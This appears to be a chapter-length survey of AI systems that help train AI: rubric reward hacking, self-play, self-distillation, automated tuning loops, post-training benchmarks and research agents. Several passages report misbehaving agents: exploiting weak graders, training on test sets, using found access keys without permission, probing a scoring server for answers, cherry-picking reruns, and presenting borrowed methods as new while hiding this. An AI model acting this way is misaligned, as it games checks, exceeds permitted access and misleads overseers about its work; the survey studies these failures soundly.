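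Mahmoud and colleagues measured reward hacking by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

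Some of that rise may have occurred because the model was running out of real improvements. False credits then make up a larger share of new credits, even if they are no more common than before. But there is other evidence that the answers got worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

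The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak grader made about seven times as many. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Graders from different families may therefore be less independent than they look, and the same could be true of the panel.

A better grader also cannot fix a bad rubric. The researchers asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer,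 and listing all the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading is much harder. The study trained only one model per setting, so the exact figures could change on a second run.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- DeepSeek used no learned reward model at all for reasoning tasks, having seen such models exploited in large-scale training. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, it used preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.
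- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. All attempts at a question face the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison fair. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and the reward on the full rubric stayed close to its usual level.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates the cheating before training begins and repairs the rubric to catch it.
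- Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of when to stop. They put the rubric in the trained model's own prompt, had it write answers, and measured how probable it found those answers without the rubric. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, whereas the weak grader's own scores kept rising to the end.

The last of these does not improve the reward, but it takes few resources and could keep a developer from training a model for 250 steps too many.

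### Generated tasks and environments

Developers also need increasingly hard problems for reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing more from a problem it already solves every time.

In mathematics, a task may be just a question and an answer. An agent needs an environment, which includes the files or software it works on, the tools it can use and a way to score the result. To make a coding environment, a developer can take a working program with tests, have a model insert a bug, and reward an agent for making the tests pass again. For tool use, a model can write an imitation booking system, add customers and flights, and write code to check that the right passenger is booked on the right flight. DeepSeek's imitation tools, built from records of real work, are environments of this sort.

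A model that writes tests for a task can get them wrong. If it treats 1900 as a leap year, its tests for a calendar program will fail correct solutions and pass those that make the same mistake. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, avoided this problem by using Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a program checks every step. Their task-writing model only had to state a theorem. They note that for coding it would also have to write the tests, and for robotics it would have to create a simulated world and a way to score what happens there.

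Even in Lean, many generated tasks are unusable. Bailey and colleagues drew 5,000 problems from a public dataset in which models had translated ordinary mathematics into Lean. They removed the ones that GPT-5 mini judged impossible because of translation errors, leaving 3,323. If GPT-5 mini was right, a model could have learned nothing from about a third of the problems.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a way to make checkable tasks in everyday language. A model writes an optimization problem in mathematical form, code that solves it, and a story that describes it, perhaps about a bakery allocating oven time. The trainee sees only the story and has to reconstruct the mathematics and the code. The system drops any problem that the trainee solves in all eight attempts or in none, since the trainee could learn nothing from it under GRPO.

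### Self-play

In self-play, a proposer writes tasks for a solver, and both improve through reinforcement learning. The two may be copies of one model or the same model in two roles, as in *Absolute Zero* (2025), which uses no outside training tasks. The model might write a short program and an input for it, then try to predict the output. Running the program shows whether the prediction is right.

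Whether this works depends on the proposer's reward. The simplest choice is to reward the proposer whenever the solver does badly, but this favours impossible tasks over instructive ones, because the solver fails them more reliably. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) took this approach, and had to penalise the proposer for straying too far from ordinary language to stop it from earning rewards with meaningless prompts.

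Most systems therefore aim for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. Bailey and colleagues gave the proposer no reward for tasks that the solver failed in all eight attempts or for the easiest 30% in each batch. For the rest, the reward was one minus the solve rate, so a task solved once in eight attempts earned 0.875. They also showed the proposer a problem the solver had not yet solved and asked for an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each task for relevance and clarity, and they multiplied the proposer's reward by that score.

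The solver was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing proofs. The researchers compared self-play with their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 problems. They fitted curves to the results and estimated that self-play would eventually solve 7% more problems. After 8 million attempts, self-play had solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

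After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than a version almost a hundred times larger. But the large model had only about 13,000 attempts, four at each problem, and was not trained on them. More attempts and training can therefore make up for size on a fixed list of problems, but the comparison doesn't show that the small model became better at mathematics than the large one.

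Without the Guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. These theorems were solvable and difficult but almost useless, because they gave the solver more training material without helping it solve more of the target problems. Even so, the estimated final solve rate was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it, a difference only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimate varied when the researchers dropped some of the data. Basing tasks on unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both this and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

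The researchers also tried training only the solver, but it soon mastered all the tasks the frozen proposer could set. The solver can also cause the breakdown. With a different training method, the solver's answers became so uniform that it solved nearly every task either always or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from.

*CompassPlay* (2026) changes the proposer's reward more fundamentally. It estimates how a task would update the solver, and rewards the proposer if that update points in the same direction as one that improves performance on a reference set. Solvers trained this way had higher average accuracy in both coding and mathematics than those trained with *Absolute Zero*. In Lean, the proposer was shown the reference set as examples, so it could learn to copy them.

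*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to pretraining. A generator learns to write small programs whose output the learner can only just learn to predict, and the learner trains on that output. Neither trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of such data improved steadily with more self-play. The method is an early proof of concept, and it can't replace the web as a source of facts such as who won an election.

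### Learning from failed attempts

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a program fails because of one wrong character, training discourages all of it, including the correct parts. The error message might identify the mistake exactly, but GRPO uses only the score.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses the message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for code that lists the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which includes n, and the feedback is that n should be left out. SDPO adds this feedback to the prompt, along with another attempt at the problem if one succeeded. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its original code, without writing anything new. The model with the feedback acts as the teacher, and the model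 without it as the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, much as in on-policy distillation.

For each possible token v, the advantage is

ln[t(v)/s(v)]

where s(v) is the probability without the feedback and t(v) the probability with it. If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Most of the other code is fine and gets an advantage near zero. SDPO can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, as long as the feedback is informative.

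Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B began at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO, which matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO's advantage was smaller for smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, presumably because a weak model makes little use of feedback. The teacher also had to change slowly. When it was always the latest version of the student, the score peaked at about 36% and training eventually broke down.

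The result attracted attention, and Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, made SDPO the human invention that AI agents had to match. But the coding test used the same problems for training and evaluation. The researchers had only held back half of each problem's test cases. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The changes in score, in percentage points, were:

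| Model | SDPO: training problems, new test cases | SDPO: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The models trained with SDPO had largely learned those particular problems. Even on the training problems, SDPO's early lead disappeared for the two Qwen models after about 160 steps, whereas the original comparison stopped at about 80. Splitting such a small benchmark leaves few problems to train on, which makes memorization more likely, but models trained with GRPO on the same problems still improved on new ones.

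SDPO can damage other skills as well. After training on biology questions, Qwen3-8B's physics score fell from 59% to 38% with SDPO and stayed at about 60% with GRPO. But when Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on coding, SDPO lowered the average score on unrelated tests by only about one point, slightly less than GRPO did.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) convincingly explains the trouble in mathematics. A model that can see the solution doesn't need to check its work, so it writes short, confident answers. On 100 problems, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer without the solution and 1,900 with it, and its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 to 9. A student that imitates this style stops checking its work, even though it can't see the solution and still needs to check. When the researchers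 fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct answers written with the solution visible, its AIME 2024 score fell from 55% to 20%. With 800 correct answers written without the solution, the score fell only to 51%. SDPO itself cut the score by about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions.

Kim and colleagues got a smaller drop by showing the teacher the solution without its chain of thought. Other remedies limit where the teacher has influence. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) blends the teacher's predictions with the original model's at points where the student is unsure. This improved average accuracy in competition mathematics by up to 4.1 points over standard self-distillation. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO only for failed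 ones, where there is a mistake to find. Hübotter and colleagues had already tried mixing the two methods on every attempt, with nine-tenths of the weight on GRPO. That helped their weakest Qwen3 model considerably and made the stronger ones slightly worse, though they measured this on the problems they had trained on.

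## Models that tune the training process

Training a model requires choosing its size, its learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and hundreds of other settings, and writing the training code. Models can now do much of this by trial and error. An agent edits the code, runs it, checks the score, keeps the edit if the score improved, and starts again.

### The basic loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a very small version called autoresearch in March 2026. The agent can change anything in the file that holds the model and the training code, but it can't change the file that prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the instructions in a third file. Every training run lasts five minutes.

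The score is the average penalty on text outside the training data:

bits per byte = sum of −log₂ q over all tokens / length of the text in bytes

As before, q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The score is averaged per byte because the number of bytes stays the same however the text is split. If it were averaged per token, the agent could improve it by splitting the text into smaller tokens, which are easier to predict one at a time.

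A loop like this needs a fixed score, budget and set of correctness checks. An agent that could edit the score might do that instead of improving the model. Without a limit on training time, it would find that longer training helps, which is already known. Code that skips part of a calculation is usually faster, so a loop that rewards speed also needs to test that the output is still correct.

Karpathy's agent made about 700 changes to nanochat, his small language model project, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026). About 20 of them helped, and those changes also helped when the network had 24 layers instead of 12. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

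The test on the larger network is important because, out of 700 changes, some will look good by luck. Suppose none of the changes had any effect, and the agent kept every one that beat the old score by two standard deviations of random noise. About 16 (2.3%) would pass, but they would be very unlikely to make a different network train 11% faster.

The loop also needs an agent that keeps going. Latent Space relays one user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 ran for over 12 hours and 118 experiments, while GPT-5.4 didn't follow the instruction to loop forever.

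### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to a population of programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. The system puts some earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and Gemini models suggest changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that the fast Gemini Flash explores many ideas, while the stronger Gemini Pro makes more insightful suggestions. The evaluator then runs each new program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go into the database for use in later prompts.

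The system is also designed to preserve variety, for example by keeping good programs of different lengths or letting several populations develop separately. A slightly slower program may contain an idea that leads to a much faster one, and the system would lose that idea if it kept only the current fastest program.

One of AlphaEvolve's first targets was a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into pieces. Google DeepMind reported that this sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

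Amdahl's law gives p, the share of training time the kernel originally took, from the 1% reduction in training time. If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, then 0.23p = 0.01 and p is about 4.3%. If the kernel instead ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23) and p is about 5.3%. Either way, cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%.

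A 1% saving is still valuable, because on a 90-day run it frees thousands of chips for almost 22 hours. But halving the training time would take about 69 such savings, and developers presumably find the easiest ones first.

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, cut the cost of training a Gemini model by 1%, so an AI system helped train its own successor. That saving does not make the new model better at finding the next improvement. The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

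Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage), whereas earlier efforts had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than Gemini's, probably because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's code heavily. Google DeepMind did not give a new figure for Gemini's training time.

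AlphaEvolve's code is private, but its search method does not seem very hard to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### Anthropic's speed-up test

The starting code matters just as much in a test that Anthropic repeats for every Claude model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

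A 52-fold speed-up means the new code takes less than 2% of the original time, so nearly all of that time was avoidable. If the test had started from the human's version, which was already four times faster, the same final code would have counted as a 13-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result is not a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparisons on identical code more informative than the size of the speed-up.

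The comparison between models is indeed striking, with a 17-fold rise in 11 months. I would be more careful with the human figure.

 It gives the time a person needs to reach 4 times, and leaves open how far the same person would get in a week.

### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a harder job than speeding up code. Each agent must train a small pretrained model to do well on a target benchmark. It has internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful NVIDIA chip, but no starter code or training data. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring or hand in a different model, and another model checks for cheating. A full evaluation takes 28 runs, pairing each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks.

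In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. Claude wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test from the training data, and began training on about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours, the training timed out with 38% done. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and fixed a missing-file error that stopped the model from loading. With 48 minutes left, it started a last round on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in fees for Claude and up to $30 for the chip.

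Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark appeared in March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents under the same budget, as does Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

| Agent or baseline | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
| Pretrained models, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% | Rank and colleagues |
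| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% | Clark |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | Clark |
| Locus, using Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% | Clark |
| Developers' official post-trained models | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

The starting score of 7.5% is artificially low because the pretrained models often failed to answer in the required format. One scored 8.5% on a science test where guessing would give 25%. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the average to 18.1% without any training, so the best agent in March beat prompting alone by only about five points. Later agents lead by much more. Locus, from the start-up Intology, added more than ten points to Opus 5's score, which shows how much the software around a model matters.

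The official models are an imperfect baseline for human performance. Their developers used thousands of GPU hours but had to make models that were good at many things, whereas an agent can train a model for one benchmark at the expense of everything else. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of tool use, compared with 67% for Google's official version, but a user who wanted a general assistant might still prefer Google's.

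Intology also built a variant of the test with a much larger budget. Locus scored 51.6% on it using over 4,000 H100 hours, which would cost at least $10,000 at the prices Rank and colleagues assume. Clark says this beat the human baseline. Intology itself claims that the models Locus trained collectively beat the official Qwen3-1.7B, so the comparison again seems to be between several models and one general-purpose release.

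### Models that edit their own weights

In all these loops, ordinary training still sets the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models write new weights directly. They gave each Qwen3.5 model its graded answers to mathematics problems and access to its weights through Python, and let it run itself up to 20 times, with or without its edits. The software blocked gradients, the calculations that normal training relies on, and rejected edits that only imitated a change in sampling settings.

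The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, often failed to stop. In one session, about 80% of its practice answers ran out of space, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction, u, in which they differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two of the weight matrices, W, in an early layer:

W → W − 0.05uuᵀW

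Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a second series of eight sessions, the software tested each proposed edit on problems set aside for testing before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Its best edit, which added 0.5 to one type of parameter throughout the network, raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Fewer answers hit the length limit, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than better mathematics.

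Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose over the sessions and never fell, but three different scores would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

The researchers then damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with very large random numbers. The intact model, told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight in that matrix 1,397 times the typical size. It capped extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's accuracy from 0 to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. Capping values only in the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so most of the remaining loss came from the unnecessary changes to the other matrices.

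Smaller models did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew its edits after they broke the model, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0. This suggests the ability grows with size, though the evidence is one session per smaller model in a single family.

### Overfitting and larger models

An automated tuning loop finds whatever raises its score, including changes that don't help elsewhere. Some agents in PostTrainBench cheated by training on the test set, submitting an official model they had downloaded, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission.

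Overfitting is harder to spot because an agent can overfit without breaking any rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before running a large search, they ran a small one, checked the results on data the search had not used, and debugged why those results lagged behind the score it had optimized. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between their baseline and the best possible probe, but people had to keep checking whether its gains were real.

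Software can do part of this checking. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, describes a method called RRSI for agents that modify their own harness (the instructions, tools and control code around a model). RRSI limits how much an agent can change at once and screens out edits that seem aimed at a particular benchmark. It scored up to 6.0 points higher than unrestricted search on the tasks used for optimization and up to 4.3 points higher on other benchmarks. AIDE², another system in the survey, uses hidden tests to decide which changes to keep. Over eight days it found seven successive improvements to its own code, and the resulting agent matched or beat a human-engineered one on four benchmarks that AIDE² had not used.

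A gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. In a five-minute run, a small network gets through more text than a large one, and a high learning rate may help at first but cause problems later. The loop therefore favours changes that make a model learn quickly in five minutes. Yandex similarly found that some data methods helped only in shorter runs, and Anthropic found that a method its research agents had devised did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Karpathy's changes still helped in a network with twice as many layers, but a frontier model is vastly larger than either of his networks.

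### The cost of checking

Developers could avoid the problem by testing every change at full size, but this would be absurdly expensive. Suppose that checking one candidate costs a fraction c of a full training run, that the loop checks n candidates, and that the accepted changes save a fraction s of the run. The search pays for itself on the first run only if

s > nc

If each of 700 checks uses a hundred-thousandth of the full run's compute, the search uses 0.7%, slightly less than a 1% saving would recover. With checks ten times larger, the search uses 7%. Larger checks are better evidence about the full run, but the developer can run fewer of them with the same compute. The search is easier to justify if the same saving applies to many later runs.

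Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this cost for agents that improve their notes, skills or harness while their weights stay fixed. They define the RSI tax (for recursive self-improvement) as all the tokens an agent spends on improving itself, including on changes it rejects. Their simplest method just keeps a short note of lessons from failed tasks, revises it after every four tasks, and never tests the revisions. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the results were:

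| Method | Accuracy | Tokens spent on tasks | Tokens spent on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| Short note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 million | 418 million |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million |

The results for the note and Meta-Harness differ by a single task. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the note matched or beat the three elaborate methods in accuracy while using 65.6–71.0% fewer tokens on average. Checking accounted for 74.8% of the improvement cost for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI, because these methods repeatedly run old and new versions on completed tasks. EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test versions it already had.

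These streams of tasks were short, which puts methods that use many tokens at the start at a disadvantage. In the table, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note. If it stopped updating after the 89 tasks and this saving continued, its total token use would match the note's after about 1,700 tasks, including the first 89. A large company could pass that number quickly. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one order of the terminal tasks and call for repeated runs. Their figures do not measure the resources needed to tune a training run.

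Developers can save time by comparing candidates without running them on tasks. Huxiu describes one such method for coding agents, ELITE, which has several candidates explore different changes, reads their code, and merges the compatible parts. ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two methods that tested candidates on tasks scored slightly higher, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but took about 8.8 and 3.2 times as long.

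## Agents that carry out research projects

Unlike a tuning loop, which starts with a score that somebody has already chosen, a research project starts with a question. For example, a team might want to know why a model gives worse answers late in long conversations. An agent has to think of possible causes, design an experiment to distinguish between them, judge whether a small difference in the results reflects a real effect or chance, and decide when to give up on an idea. It gets no score for these decisions when it makes them, and a bad one may go unnoticed for days.

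Usually, a person picks the question and sets a budget of time, money and chips. One agent, or several in parallel, then works for days with little help. Parallel agents need a way to share what they find, or they will repeat one another's failures. The experiments below differ mainly in how people decide whether the agents succeeded.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. To imitate this, the researchers used a small model to teach a larger one. The small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, guessed which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, then had to learn from these guesses, many of which were wrong. The agents' job was to find a training method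 that got the most out of the bad labels. Their score was

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and achieved a best result of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

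Each agent worked on its own isolated machine but could post findings to a shared forum and upload its code for the others. A separate server held the correct labels and scored the agents' predictions. The agents had no prescribed workflow. In earlier trial runs, a fixed sequence of steps had made them rush into full experiments before testing the underlying assumption on a small scale.

People gave each agent a different, rather vague starting direction, which helped a lot. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

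The comparison with the two researchers is less impressive than it looks. One of the agents' methods trained the student first on the half of the labels for which the teacher's confidence was highest, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. This simple method recovered 0.68 of the gap, almost three times the best human result, so the human baseline can't have been very demanding. The two researchers were also adjusting existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones.

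The agents could also check their score on the test data as often as they liked. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and learned from the change in score which answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Others ran the same method with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched them, the agents found new ones.

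A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. The agents' best method also worked for judging mathematics and code, and a second worked for mathematics but not for code. The researchers then tried one of the stronger methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. This method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment, estimates where the teacher tends to go wrong and corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences. At production scale it gained half a point, which was within the noise, because Sonnet's preferences on that data were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they tried only one way of asking. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

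Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the goal was again to improve a score.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also told how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

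Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5's proposals beat the researcher's choices at 51% of these 129 moments, and Claude Mythos Preview's did so at 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals beat the researcher's choices only about 20% of the time.

The gap between 64% and 20% is expected, given how Anthropic chose the moments. Even if a model's ideas were on average exactly as good as the researcher's, they would usually look better at moments where the researcher is known to have gone wrong, and worse where the researcher is known to have done well. So neither figure measures how often Claude beats a researcher overall.

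To estimate that rate, we would need to know how often researchers go wrong. Suppose every decision belongs to one of the two kinds, and a share b of them are mistakes. Then the model wins overall at a rate of

0.64b + 0.20(1 − b)

which reaches one half only when b is about 0.68. Researchers would have to take a wrong turn at two decisions in three before Mythos Preview's judgement was as good as theirs. The true share is surely lower than that for competent people, although Anthropic did not measure it, and many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

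Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison with people, and uses the 129 moments to compare models with one another. The test is reasonable for that purpose, since every model faces the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, though with 129 moments each figure could be off by about eight points. Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's path with a guess about the alternative.

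Even a model that loses most of these comparisons could be useful as a second opinion, if a researcher could tell which of its objections to take seriously.

### Trying to match human researchers

Two independent groups have given agents a question that human researchers had already answered, without letting them see the answer.

Owen and Bye ran the first of these tests, InnovationEval, at Epoch AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline, and compared the results with SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier, which neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

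GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the figure fell to 15%, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, according to Owen and Bye.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both agents also presented methods as new in their write-ups, although their reasoning showed that the methods were based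 on earlier work.

Models also had difficulty implementing the idea when they knew it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had evidently seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

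These numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, SDPO is an odd method to compare against, because its gains on coding problems largely disappeared when Adhinarta and colleagues tested it on new ones. If InnovationEval's score has the same weakness, an agent with a less impressive but more general method would score too low. Second, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, so the model's 2% may understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from it.

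Kirgis and colleagues ran the second test, which had no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble the data it is suited to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for chips, and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

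The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own.

But on a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents went wrong when their first ideas failed. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, took a negative result as final, and moved on to something less interesting. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the week arguing that no good detector of this kind could exist.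 One of the paper's authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Both agents had time to spare and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a person with four days left might have started again.

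The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is close. I don't think any of this is enough to explain scores of 1 and 2. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. Sol did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

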